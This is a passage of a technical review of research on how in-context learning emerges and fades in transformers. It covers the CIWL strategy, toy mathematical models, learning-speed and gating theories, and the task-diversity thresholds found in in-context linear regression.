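Rare words give a model less chance to memorise, but they seem to delay the fading of ICL more than prevent it. When Chan, Chen and colleagues raised the number of rare classes in an artificial task from 5 to 95, ICL lasted longer but still faded with enough data. In the MultiBERTs, too, context stayed useful for longer with rare words. Too much skew can hurt performance. When Anand and colleagues trained small models on very skewed data, the models memorised the common words and failed completely on the rarest ones.

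A model also cannot predict text perfectly from memory. In the same artificial task, ICL never faded when the inputs were noisy enough to keep recall unreliable. But a harder task favours ICL only if the context helps with what makes it hard. Suppose each item has a usual label but gets the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. A model that recalls the usual label is then wrong 10 per cent of the time. Copying the label from the context is always right if the error is the same throughout a sequence, but it is wrong 18 per cent of the time if errors occur independently, because either the label in the context or the one being predicted may be faulty.

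Text often resembles the first case. A name or an unusual use of a word tends to keep its meaning throughout a document, and the document is the best guide to that meaning. Ambiguity had a similar effect in Anand and colleagues' small models, which relied on context even for unambiguous words when half the words could be either a noun or an adjective, but memorised when only 1 per cent could. But the start of a document offers little context, so pretraining always rewards some recall too. Chan, Chen and colleagues suggest that this could bias a model towards recall even where context would work equally well.

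The evidence that weight decay preserves ICL is weaker. Developers commonly use weight decay when training language models. In the small experiments, it seemed to preserve ICL on Omniglot but not in modular arithmetic. Anand and colleagues found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference to the loss of structural ICL.

Seeing most documents only once or a few times should help a model keep ICL, because it has less opportunity to memorise them. But ICL faded on Omniglot even though whole sequences almost never repeated, so the fading seems to depend on how often individual items recur. Common words and facts recur constantly even in a single pass through a large body of text. Pythia-1.4B lost its ability to handle unseen tokens even though it was trained for roughly one pass over its data.

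## What takes over when in-context learning fades?

On Omniglot, the hybrid strategy CIWL seems to replace ICL, rather than pure recall. In their 2025 paper on "strategy coopetition", Singh and colleagues traced CIWL to particular attention heads. They also found that it shares part of its circuitry with ICL, which may explain why ICL appears in the first place. ("Coopetition" is a term from game theory for rivals that also cooperate.)

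### A model small enough to take apart

The researchers scaled down the 2023 experiment so they could study individual attention heads. Their transformer had two layers instead of 12, with eight heads in each and no feed-forward layers. Each training sequence contained a query and only two image-label pairs, one from the query's class and one from another. They used 12,800 Omniglot classes of 20 drawings each, and each class again kept the same label throughout training.

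ICL still rose and fell in this small model. Different random starting weights changed the timing but not the overall pattern. However, ICL emerged when the model learned its own position encodings but not when it used either of two standard fixed schemes, perhaps because those schemes made previous-token heads harder to learn.

Adding feed-forward layers, which practical transformers have, made little difference in the main setting. But with five drawings per class instead of 20, ICL faded and then came back. The researchers therefore focused on models without feed-forward layers, where it was clearer which strategy a model ended up with.

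### Between context and recall

CIWL uses the context only to narrow down the possible labels, then relies on the weights to choose between them. For this to work, the right label has to be somewhere in the context, but it can be next to the wrong character.

Singh and colleagues define the CIWL strategy using two tests. In both, the context contains no example of the query's class. The CIWL test still includes the correct label in the context, paired with a different character, while the IWL test leaves that label out. A model uses CIWL if it beats chance on the CIWL test but not on the IWL test.

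Suppose character X has the label 24 in training, Y has 37 and Z has 41, and the query is a new drawing of X.

| Context | Answer by ICL | Answer by CIWL | Answer by pure IWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| X with 24, Y with 37 (training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X with 37, Y with 24 (flip test) | 37 | 24 | 24 |
| Y with 24, Z with 41 (CIWL test) | A guess between 24 and 41 | 24 | 24 |
| Y with 37, Z with 41 (IWL test) | A guess between 37 and 41 | A guess between 37 and 41 | 24 |
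| X with 0, Y with 1 (ICL test) | 0 | A guess between 0 and 1 | 24 |

The three strategies differ on the last sequence. ICL finds the other drawing of X and copies its label, 0. Pure IWL gives 24 whatever the context contains. CIWL can only output 0 or 1, and training has not linked X to either.

At the end of training, the model scored 98.7 per cent on the CIWL test. That score counts only the outputs for the two labels in the context, so chance is 50 per cent. On the IWL test, where the model must choose the right label from all 12,800, it reached 0.08 per cent even after the researchers trained it 16 times as long. That is about ten times chance, but still negligible.

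The model showed slight pure recall. When the researchers switched off every attention head, so that no information from the context could reach the query, the model still rated the right label above a random alternative 62 per cent of the time. But when they left the heads working and blocked the direct route that bypasses them, the CIWL score fell only to 96.7 per cent, which suggests that the heads account for almost all of the model's CIWL performance.

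Training gives the model little reason to learn full recall, because it never has to pick the right label out of all 12,800.

Singh's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, compares CIWL with task recognition in language models. In task recognition, a model uses the examples in a prompt to identify a task it already knows, rather than to learn a new one. For instance, the labels "positive" and "negative" may be enough to make a model judge the tone of a film review, even if the examples pair them with the wrong reviews. Singh also cites Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion that some induction heads in language models later turn into heads that identify tasks. The comparison with CIWL is an analogy for now, because the CIWL circuit described below comes from a two-layer model trained on labelled drawings.

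### A gradual switch

The induction heads formed early, after an initial period with little progress. ICL then dominated, and the flip score peaked. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the model could use both strategies, but the balance shifted towards CIWL. The flip score fell to one half, where the two strategies were equally strong, and eventually to zero. At 32 sequences per step, 20 million sequences take 625,000 steps, far fewer than the 50 million steps of the longest 2023 runs.

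The flip score therefore fell because of two changes. First, the model used stored labels more often when the two strategies conflicted, although it could still read new pairings with the labels 0 and 1. Later it lost that ability as well.

### One layer changes and the other stays

At the end of training, the second-layer heads attend from the query mainly to the label that the query's class had in training, regardless of which character is next to that label. They copy this label to the output. To check whether this attention determines the answer, Singh and colleagues left one second-layer head active at a time and set by hand how it divided its attention between the two labels. The model's answers matched the division almost perfectly.

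In effect, the model has learned thousands of rules of the form "if 24 came earlier and the query is an X, answer 24". Such rules need only one layer, and a one-layer transformer learned CIWL just as well, though it never developed ICL. The two-layer model still relied heavily on its first layer. The researchers removed the first layer's contribution to different parts of the computation and measured the model's score on the CIWL test.

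| Where the first layer's contribution was removed | CIWL score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98.7 |
| The output directly | 98.5 |
| The query's side of the second-layer comparison | 95.4 |
| The context's side of the comparison | 57.5 |
| The information that second-layer heads copy | 59.3 |

This reliance probably arises because CIWL reuses the induction heads that ICL used. Under ICL, the previous-token heads copied information about each character to the label after it, and the induction heads matched the query with that information.

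Under CIWL, the first-layer heads at the label positions attend to the labels themselves, so the position of the 24 holds information about 24 rather than about the character next to it. The second-layer head still compares the query with whatever is at each label position and copies the label that matches best. Singh and colleagues believe the first layer now turns each label into a typical representation of its class, so that the label 24 resembles an X, but they could not verify this step directly.

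They have better evidence that the switch takes place in the first half of the network. They saved checkpoints throughout training and combined the first half of one with the second half of another, without retraining. The first half consists of the weights that encode the inputs and the first layer, and the second half of the second layer and the output weights.

In one experiment, researchers took the second layer from the end of training, when CIWL dominated, and joined it to the first layer from each earlier checkpoint. For checkpoints after the initial flat period, the combined model behaved almost exactly as the original had at that checkpoint. So the second layer of a model that had lost ICL could still perform ICL when given input from an earlier first layer.

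In the other experiment, they kept the model's first half from one chosen checkpoint and took the second half from later ones. The combined model's balance between ICL and CIWL hardly changed from that of the chosen checkpoint, however much further the second half had trained.

The first half also includes the weights that encode images and labels, so these swaps do not show that the first-layer heads are responsible. The evidence about the heads comes from their attention patterns and from disabling them. At checkpoints around the peak of ICL, disabling three first-layer heads that attended to the previous token reduced the ICL score to chance.

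The first layer is also where the two strategies compete. A head's attention weights sum to one, so the more it attends to the label itself, the less it can attend to the previous token. But the layer has eight heads, and in principle some could attend to the label and others to the previous token, so this limit alone does not explain why ICL disappears altogether.

Limited capacity may also affect how the second layer works under CIWL. Its eight heads, each working with vectors of only eight numbers, have to handle 12,800 associations. On average, their attention to the right label levelled off at about 80 per cent. Sharpening one head's attention improved its answers when it was the only active head, but often made the whole model worse when the others were active too. Singh and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the heads store the associations jointly, in overlapping form.

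### Why in-context learning appears at all

It is puzzling that ICL appears first if CIWL prevails in the end. A model does not seem to need ICL to reach CIWL. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, ICL never appeared, but CIWL still developed on nearly the same schedule.

Another possibility is that the random starting weights happen to contain most of an ICL circuit. The researchers restarted training from the same weights with the three important first-layer heads disabled from the beginning. ICL still emerged with only a slight delay, so it does not seem to depend on those heads starting with favorable weights.

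Singh and colleagues' own explanation is that learning CIWL helps build the second layer that ICL needs. They first trained a model on ICL-only data, reshuffling the labels between sequences so that stored labels were useless. The model got stuck at a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the loss from giving each of the two labels in the context a probability of one half. On the ordinary data, where CIWL also works, ICL had emerged quickly.

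They then repeated the ICL-only training, but took the second half of the model from the end of the ordinary run, kept its weights fixed, and trained only the first half. This time the model learned ICL quickly, even though the fixed weights came from a model that relied on CIWL.

However, those weights had been through a period of ICL and might have kept something useful from it. To rule this out, the researchers trained another model on CIWL-only data, in which the right label was always in the context but no character matched the query, so ICL could not have helped. They took the second half from different checkpoints of this model and again trained the first half on ICL-only data. The model learned ICL if the second half came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into the CIWL-only run, but not if it came from earlier or later. Presumably the earlier weights were too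 undeveloped, and the later ones too specialised for stored labels.

This is the best evidence that the strategies cooperate, because it shows that learning CIWL alone can produce a second layer that ICL can use. But this may hold only for closely related networks. Singh explains that both runs started from the same random weights because networks with different starting weights may represent the same information in incompatible ways.

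The timing does not match ordinary training either, where ICL was already present after about 3 million sequences. The CIWL-only run took about 10 million to produce usable weights. In ordinary training, both strategies probably shape the second layer from early on, so the borrowing experiment does not show that CIWL builds the layer first and ICL then takes it over.

ICL also emerges only if CIWL has not fully formed. When the researchers switched the CIWL-only model to ordinary data at an early checkpoint, ICL appeared and then faded as usual, but it never appeared when they switched after CIWL had fully formed. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why ICL failed to emerge with only 1,600 characters and five drawings of each. With so few associations to learn, CIWL may develop too quickly for ICL to get started.

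Stored associations sometimes delay ICL rather than help it emerge. In the two-layer transformers studied in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), IWL develops first and delays the induction head by weakening its training signal.

### A toy model of the two strategies

Singh and colleagues condensed their explanation into a small mathematical model. It contains no transformer, only four vectors that training adjusts to minimise the loss

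$$L = (E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu_1)\, E_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha \sum_{i,l} (a_i d_l)^2$$

where the errors of the two strategies are

$$E_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_{i,j,k} (a_i b_j c_k - a_i^* b_j^* c_k^*)^2$$

$$E_{\text{CIWL}} = \sum_{l,j,k} (d_l b_j c_k - d_l^* b_j^* c_k^*)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the $i$-th number in the vector $\mathbf{a}$, and likewise for the other vectors. A star marks a target value. Each error is the sum, over all products of one number from each of three vectors, of the squared difference between the product and its target.

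| Part | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{a}$ | The first-layer circuit for ICL, which attends to the previous token |
| $\mathbf{d}$ | The first-layer circuit for CIWL, which attends to the label itself |
| $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ | The second-layer circuits that both strategies share |
| $\alpha$ | The strength of the competition between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ |
| $\mu_1$ | An offset that leaves some loss even when ICL is perfect |

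Each strategy multiplies three vectors together, so it works only when all three are right. This produces a long initial plateau like the one in real training. The two errors are also multiplied, so without the offset only one strategy would need to succeed. Because $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ appear in both errors, progress on them helps both strategies. The competition term is zero only if $\mathbf{a}$ or $\mathbf{d}$ is zero, so it penalises keeping both.

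To see the effect of the offset, suppose an unlearned strategy has an error of 1, a fully learned one has an error of 0, and the competition term equals $\alpha$ when the model has fully learned both. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used in the simulations, the total loss is as follows.

| What the model has learned | Loss if $\mu_1 = 0.1$ | Loss if $\mu_1 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 1.1 | 1 |
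| ICL only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | 0 | 0 |

In the simulations, $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ each had 20 numbers and $\mathbf{d}$ had 160. Longer vectors take longer to learn, so the model learned ICL first. If $\mu_1$ is positive, some loss remains after that, which the model can reduce by learning $\mathbf{d}$. As $\mathbf{d}$ grows, the competition term pushes $\mathbf{a}$ towards zero. The pressure to keep $\mathbf{a}$ accurate also weakens, because the loss multiplies the error of ICL by the error of CIWL, which is shrinking. ICL therefore disappears while the total loss keeps falling, as in the transformer.

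If $\mu_1$ is zero, perfect ICL brings the first part of the loss to zero. Learning $\mathbf{d}$ can't lower that part any further, so the competition term shrinks $\mathbf{d}$ to zero. ICL then lasts because it was learned first, even though CIWL could have solved the task equally well.

The researchers ran each version from 12 random starting points. With $\mu_1 = 0.1$, ICL generally rose and then faded, although a few runs never left the initial plateau. With $\mu_1 = 0$, ICL no longer faded.

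This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers built the offset, the competition and the difference in speed into the toy model. A match they had not planned is more persuasive. When the toy model had almost learned ICL, its error on CIWL briefly rose before falling again, and the researchers then found a similar bump in the transformer's loss on the CIWL test. They suspect that competition causes the bump but do not fully understand it.

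### Where the offset might come from

The toy model does not explain why a real transformer would have a positive offset. Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence, so any advantage of CIWL must come from greater confidence. A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, while one that gives it 0.999 has a loss of about 0.001. Both are 100 per cent accurate, but further training can still reduce the loss by moving the model from the first probability towards the second.

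In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that ICL has a disadvantage because attention can match the query to the context only imperfectly. Attention gives every position at least a little weight, so a head that copies the right label always mixes in a little of the wrong one. The discovery of CIWL weakens this version of the idea, because CIWL copies labels through the same second-layer heads and so has the same limitation.

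The 2025 version is about what the heads have to match. Under ICL, a head compares the query with another drawing of the same character, and both drawings vary between sequences. Under CIWL, it compares the query with a representation of the label, which is the same for every drawing, so only the query varies. The extra variation under ICL will make its predictions slightly less confident on average if poor matches move some attention to the wrong label.

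This could help explain why ICL declined more steeply in the 2023 experiments when each class had more exemplars. But adding exemplars also changes how often each drawing appears in training, so that result does not isolate the effect of match quality.

The imperfect-match hypothesis predicts that ICL will last if the context contains an exact copy of the query, and it did last in the researchers' experiments. The researchers did not measure the offset, for example by comparing the lowest loss each strategy can reach on the same sequences. An exact copy might also make ICL quicker to learn, so this result supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

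## What decides which strategy is learned first and which lasts?

In the toy model with shared circuits, Singh and colleagues assumed that ICL is quicker to learn. Other researchers have tried to derive how fast a model learns each strategy from properties of the data, such as the number of classes and the length of the context. In most of their models, they compare ICL with pure recall (IWL), which is easier to analyse than CIWL. They largely agree on which strategy a model learns first but disagree on why ICL fades.

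### Why in-context learning arrives suddenly

In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) replaced the Omniglot drawings with random vectors, whose statistics are easy to control. Each context had eight labeled items, and there were 32 possible labels. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small feed-forward classifier. It still reproduced the main effects of burstiness, class numbers, variation and skew that Chan and colleagues had found in 2022 with a 12-layer network.

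Accuracy on new classes first rose slowly from about 1 in 32 towards 1 in 8, as the network learned to pick a label from the context at random. It then jumped to nearly 100 per cent, just as the previous-token head and the induction head formed.

Reddy explains the jump with a model of just three adjustable numbers. The number $p$ sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it, $m$ how strongly the query attends to a matching item, and $r$ how strongly the classifier responds to the label that attention delivers. With $N$ pairs in the context and $L$ possible labels, the loss is

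$$\log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

where

$$z = \frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}\,r, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}\,r, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p + N}$$

Here $z$ is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that are not in the context.

All three numbers start at zero. Changing $p$ or $m$ alone has no effect at first, because $r$ multiplies everything. In this slow phase, raising $r$ rules out labels absent from the context, which can lower the loss from 3.47 to 2.08 with 8 pairs and 32 labels. Once $r$ is large, a small increase in $m$ begins to separate the right label from the others in the context. Raising $p$ then multiplies the effect of $m$ by up to nine, and because $y$ is in an exponent, the loss drops suddenly.

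The model predicts that ICL will be hard to learn if every label appears in every context, because guessing a label from the context is then no better than guessing from all the labels. Reddy tested this in the full network, and only two of six runs learned ICL. The guessing phase therefore helps, although those two runs learned ICL without it. It isn't always enough, since the model that Singh and colleagues trained on ICL-only data got stuck in this phase.

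Muşat and colleagues also suggest that a few numbers can describe the process. They reduced a simplified two-layer transformer to 19 numbers, three of which make up the induction head. When they trained only those three, the head formed slightly sooner.

### A race between two learning speeds

Reddy also suggested that a network learns ICL and IWL independently until the loss is close to zero, so it ends up relying mostly on whichever it learns faster. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) turned this into a quantitative theory. In the paper's task, each token contains both an item and its label, so a single attention layer can perform ICL. The context has $N = 100$ items from a fixed set of $K$, each labelled +1 or −1, and the query is an exact copy of one of the items in the context.

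The network learned only recall when the set had far fewer than 10,000 items, and only ICL when it had far more. Nguyen and Reddy concluded that this threshold depends on learning speed rather than capacity, at least in this network. When they trained the feed-forward part separately on up to 50,000 items, its errors shrank fast enough to suggest that it would eventually memorise them all.

In their theory, the attention head and the feed-forward network each produce evidence for a label, and the model adds the two together. The head needs a sharp match between query and context, measured by $\beta$, and a strong influence on the answer, measured by $w$. Early in training these grow at the rates

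$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w e^{\beta}$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that recall assigns to the wrong label, and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1. $w$ and $\beta$ speed up each other's growth, which produces a long plateau and then a jump. As recall improves, $c_1$ falls and ICL is learned more slowly. If recall becomes nearly perfect before the jump, ICL never appears. Until ICL is learned, it has almost no effect on recall.

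According to the theory, the time needed to learn ICL is proportional to the context length $N$. Nguyen and Reddy measured the time needed to memorise $K$ items in separate runs without attention, and found that it grows roughly as $K^{0.7}$. Setting the two times equal gives the threshold:

$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7} \approx N^{1.43}$$

Doubling the context length should therefore multiply the threshold by about 2.7. Varying $N$ in the full network gave a measured exponent of 1.41. This strongly supports the prediction because the prediction came from runs in which ICL was impossible. But the linear delay may be specific to this kind of task. For a transformer that must also learn to link each label to the item before it, Muşat and colleagues derived a delay that grows with the square of the context length.

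The theory also explains why identical settings can give opposite results. The time to learn ICL depends exponentially on the starting value of $\beta$, so small random differences in that value can greatly change how long learning takes. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold that differed only in their random seed, and most either learned ICL early or never learned it.

ICL also failed much more often when every context had exactly 50 labels of each kind. Normally one label is slightly more common, which makes it slightly more likely to be the answer. Learning this weak clue pushes $w$ in the right direction, much as guessing from the context does in Reddy's experiment.

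### How slow memorising could undo it

Once the network has learned ICL, few errors remain to drive memorising, which slows by a factor of about $e^{-w}$ but does not stop. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$ on $w$, the loss is now approximately

$$c_3 e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}$$

where $c_3$ starts near 1 and shrinks as recall improves. The first term rewards a large $w$ and the second penalises it. They balance when $we^w = c_3/\lambda$. As recall improves, the reward for a large $w$ shrinks while the penalty stays, so $w$ declines.

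The table shows this calculation for $\lambda = 0.001$. The last column is the probability that the attention head alone gives the right label.

| $c_3$ | $w$ | Probability of the right label, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 97 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 85 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 50 |

The feed-forward network still produces an arbitrary answer for an item outside the training set. When $w$ is small, the arbitrary answer outweighs the context, and accuracy on new items falls to chance.

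Without weight decay, $w$ does not shrink and ICL lasts. In the full one-layer network, Nguyen and Reddy reproduced fading only when weight decay was stronger in the attention head than in the feed-forward part. Stronger weight decay made ICL fade sooner, and in some runs with weight decay on the attention layer, the network never learned ICL.

### Choosing the more accurate source

Chan, Chen and colleagues turned their idea that a model relies on the more accurate source into a theory that does not need weight decay. Their model has a recall predictor $g$, which stores a separate answer for each item $x$, and an in-context predictor $h$, which averages the labels in the context according to how similar their items are to the query. A gate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, decides how much to rely on each for the whole input $\tilde{x}$, meaning the query with its context:

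$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\,g(x) + (1 - \alpha(\tilde{x}))\,h(\tilde{x})$$

After $n$ sightings of an item, the error of recall exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The minimum error of ICL depends on how many labels in the context are wrong for the query. When $k$ of the $\ell$ labels in the context are wrong, the share of weight that $h$ gives to them is at least about

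$$\frac{k}{k + (\ell-k)e^{2\sqrt{B}}}$$

where $B$ limits how sharply $h$ can distinguish between items. With eight examples and $B = 1$, this minimum is 2 per cent for one wrong label, 12 per cent for four and 49 per cent for seven.

Suppose ICL always has an error of 0.05, and recall has an error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after the model has seen a class $n$ times. Recall matches ICL after 400 sightings and is better from then on. Reaching 400 sightings takes 4,000 sequences for a class that appears once in every 10, and 640,000 for a class that appears once in every 1,600. A model can therefore rely on recall for common classes while still using the context for rare ones.

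A model's error on future data can't be measured during training, but each new sequence tests the model before its weights change. Chan, Chen and colleagues use this to bound the model's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. They show that the regret against the best recall predictor is at most the regret from learning the gate plus the regret from learning recall. If both of these regrets grow more slowly than the number of sequences, the model's average loss approaches that of the best recall predictor. An extended result covers the best choice between the two predictors.

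A gate that learns from total losses switches late because recall's early mistakes still count toward its total. In the illustration, the totals become equal only after about 1,540 sightings, rather than 400.

However, the gate has a separate setting for every complete sequence, and the bound on its regret grows with the number of different sequences. If nearly every sequence is new, as in the Omniglot experiments, the bound guarantees nothing unless the gate can generalise from one sequence to another. The theory also leaves out the time needed to learn $h$, so it cannot explain the initial plateau.

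Their experiments on artificial data mostly fit the theory. The data had five common classes, which supplied 90 per cent of the queries, and five rare ones. Each context had one example, which was relevant 90 per cent of the time. With more training data, a two-layer transformer stopped using the context first for common classes. At intermediate amounts of data, it used recall for common classes and ICL for rare ones. These runs compared datasets of different sizes after the same number of training steps, so they show ICL fading with more data rather than with longer training. In another experiment with four examples per context, the transformer never learned ICL when only one was relevant.

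The researchers also trained models for millions of steps on data where the context is always relevant and either strategy can work perfectly. With one example in the context, ICL did not fade on the artificial data. On Omniglot, with one relevant and one irrelevant example, it weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared.

The theory would predict this difference if irrelevant examples limit ICL. But Chan, Chen and colleagues could not check whether recall was more accurate on Omniglot, because they would have needed a model that relies only on context, and a transformer trained only on relevant contexts may still learn recall.

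*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) found a similar dependence on reliability. After 50,000 steps, models favoured recall when the right answers stayed stable during training, and favoured ICL when the answers changed but the context was a reliable guide to them. On Omniglot, the reliability of the context mattered most across a wide range of conditions. These results measure the preference at one point in training, so they are stronger evidence that models favour the more accurate strategy than they are for any particular explanation of fading.

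### When recall comes first

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* covers the opposite order, in which a model learns recall before ICL. The model sees pairs of tokens and then the first token of another pair, and has to predict the second. Common tokens have a usual partner, as "Isaac" might have "Newton", while rare tokens have none that the model could memorise. Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The paper proves that established recall shrinks the gradient for the ICL circuit to approximately

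$$f_r + (1 - f_r)f_v$$

times its original size. Here $f_r$ is the share of queries with a rare token, and $f_v$ is the share of common queries whose partner in the context is not the usual one.

If 10 per cent of queries are rare and 5 per cent of common queries have an unusual partner, the gradient shrinks to 14.5 per cent of its original size. If neither occurs, it shrinks to almost nothing, because recall already answers every query. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that ICL never appeared on ordinary data once CIWL had fully formed, although CIWL is a different circuit from the one in the theorem.

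The proof covers an attention-only transformer with fixed value matrices and perpendicular token vectors. It also assumes that recall is nearly perfect on the usual pairs, that the vocabulary is very large, and that the query's usual partner does not appear in an unrelated pair in the context. The last condition often fails with a small vocabulary, such as the 16 common tokens in the paper's experiments.

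The experiment is also a weak test of the theorem because nine in ten of its tokens were rare. The gradient should therefore have kept at least 90 per cent of its size, so recall could have slowed ICL only slightly by shrinking the gradient.

The same experiment shows how ICL can hide stored knowledge. The trained model scored 22 per cent on a recall test, but 99 per cent when the researchers kept only its recall circuit.

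A second theorem shows that when the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a context with many pairs, the gradient for ICL is about $b$ times as large. This gives a reason why burstiness would favour ICL, as it did in the 2022 experiments.

Neither theorem predicts fading. A smaller gradient slows the formation of an ICL circuit but does not remove an existing one. Removal requires something else, such as weight decay or competition for shared parts.

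### Where the accounts disagree

Nguyen and Reddy's theory predicts that ICL will last if a network is trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. But in 2023 experiments on Omniglot, ICL faded without weight decay, and adding it seemed to preserve ICL. Nguyen and Reddy point out that weight decay on the whole network can also slow memorising, which could explain why it helped. Their theory also fits the finding that ICL still faded when only the attention layers had weight decay. But it does not explain why ICL faded without weight decay, so weight decay is probably one cause among several.

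Blocking ICL tests whether a model learns the two strategies independently. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, ICL greatly slows memorising once ICL appears, so a model that cannot learn ICL should memorise much sooner. But when Singh and colleagues blocked ICL in 2025, CIWL developed on nearly the same schedule as it did without the block. Their experiment with borrowed layers also showed that learning CIWL can help ICL, whereas in the theories of independent circuits recall can only hinder it. The results and theories may conflict because they involve different types of recall. CIWL shares attention heads with ICL, which pure recall need not do.

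The gate theory predicts that ICL will fade only where recall becomes more accurate. ICL faded earlier on common classes, which supports this prediction, but it also faded on very noisy Omniglot images, where recall never became more accurate. A difference in confidence might still explain the Omniglot result. Measuring the lowest loss each strategy can reach would test both this explanation and the offset in the toy model with shared circuits.

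The accounts also differ on whether more variety in the data only postpones fading. In the gate theory, rare classes delay the point where recall takes over, if it can take over at all. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of two thresholds of variety in a related task with a finite set of sequence-generating rules. Learning speed sets the lower threshold, above which the ability to handle new rules appears. Limited capacity seems to set the upper one, above which the ability lasts indefinitely. Between the two, the ability fades, but halving the distance to the upper threshold makes it last about four times as long.

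## Why does a model trained on a limited set of tasks first solve new ones and later fail at them?

Gibson and colleagues found their two thresholds in experiments where each training sequence follows one task from a limited pool. An advantage of such experiments over Omniglot is that researchers can calculate what a perfect memoriser and a perfect generaliser would predict, and compare a model with both throughout training. The best-studied version uses linear regression, fitting a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to noisy points.

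### Two ideal predictors

In in-context linear regression, a task is a hidden list of numbers, $w$. Each sequence consists of inputs $x_i$ and answers

$$y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The model has to predict the answer to the next input. Before training, researchers draw a pool of $M$ tasks from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Every training sequence uses one of these tasks, though its inputs and noise are new. To find out whether the model can solve new tasks, the researchers test it on fresh draws from the same distribution.

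The generalising predictor is the best possible one for fresh tasks. It is ridge regression, which fits the examples in the context while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Each row of $X$ is an input from the context, $y$ lists the answers, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in the formula.

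The memorising predictor is the best possible one for training sequences. Its estimate is an average of the training tasks $w_m$, weighted by how well each fits the context:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m w_m, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m^\top x_i)^2\right)$$

The weights $p_m$ add up to one. This predictor also needs the context, but only to work out which of its stored tasks applies.

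Suppose $w$ is a single number, the only training tasks are +1 and −1, and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The context holds four examples at $x = 1$, all with the answer 0.5, which is what a new task of 0.5 would give without noise. Ridge regression estimates

$$\frac{4 \times 0.5}{4 + 0.25} \approx 0.47$$

The memorising predictor gives weight only to the two training tasks. The squared errors add up to 1 for task +1 and 9 for task −1, so the weights are proportional to $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-18}$. Task +1 therefore gets almost nine million times as much weight as task −1, and the estimate is about 1.0, twice the true value.

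The table compares the two predictors on this new task and on the training task +1. The last two columns give the average squared error of the estimate when the four answers contain noise.

| True task | Ridge estimate, no noise | Memoriser's estimate, no noise | Ridge error with noise | Memoriser's error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (training) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.059 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 (new) | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.056 | 0.27 |

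Training therefore favours the memorising predictor, which fails on new tasks. Its advantage is largest when the context is short. In this example, ridge regression's average error on the training tasks falls from 0.2 with one example to 0.015 with sixteen, which leaves less for memorising to improve. But memorising always has some advantage, so it is harder to explain here why models solve new tasks at all than why they later fail at them.

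### How many training tasks are enough?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained eight-layer transformers on task pools of different sizes. Each task was a list of eight numbers, and each sequence had up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 tasks, the trained model closely matched the memorising predictor, so it did well on training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor would, even though its training loss was higher than it needed to be.

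To test whether a larger pool simply takes longer to memorise, Raventós and colleagues gave the models more sequences from each task without adding tasks. The extra data made models trained on 1,024 to 16,384 tasks less like ridge regression, and models trained on 32,768 or more tasks more like it. The researchers call this crossover the task-diversity threshold. Above it, more training moved the models further from memorising the tasks, even though they saw thousands of sequences from each task and could have lowered their loss by memorising them.

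The transformer also doesn't seem to be memorising the tasks imprecisely. The researchers compared it with a memorising predictor that blurs every stored task by whatever amount works best on new tasks. With a moderate number of training tasks, the transformer still did better.

Fading appears below the threshold, which lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks in a smaller, four-layer transformer. With fewer tasks, the model's predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away. For pools of up to 1,024 tasks, the training time before this turn was roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. Above the threshold, the predictions were still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps. Extending the trend from smaller pools would put the turn before that point, so too little training probably does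 not explain its absence.

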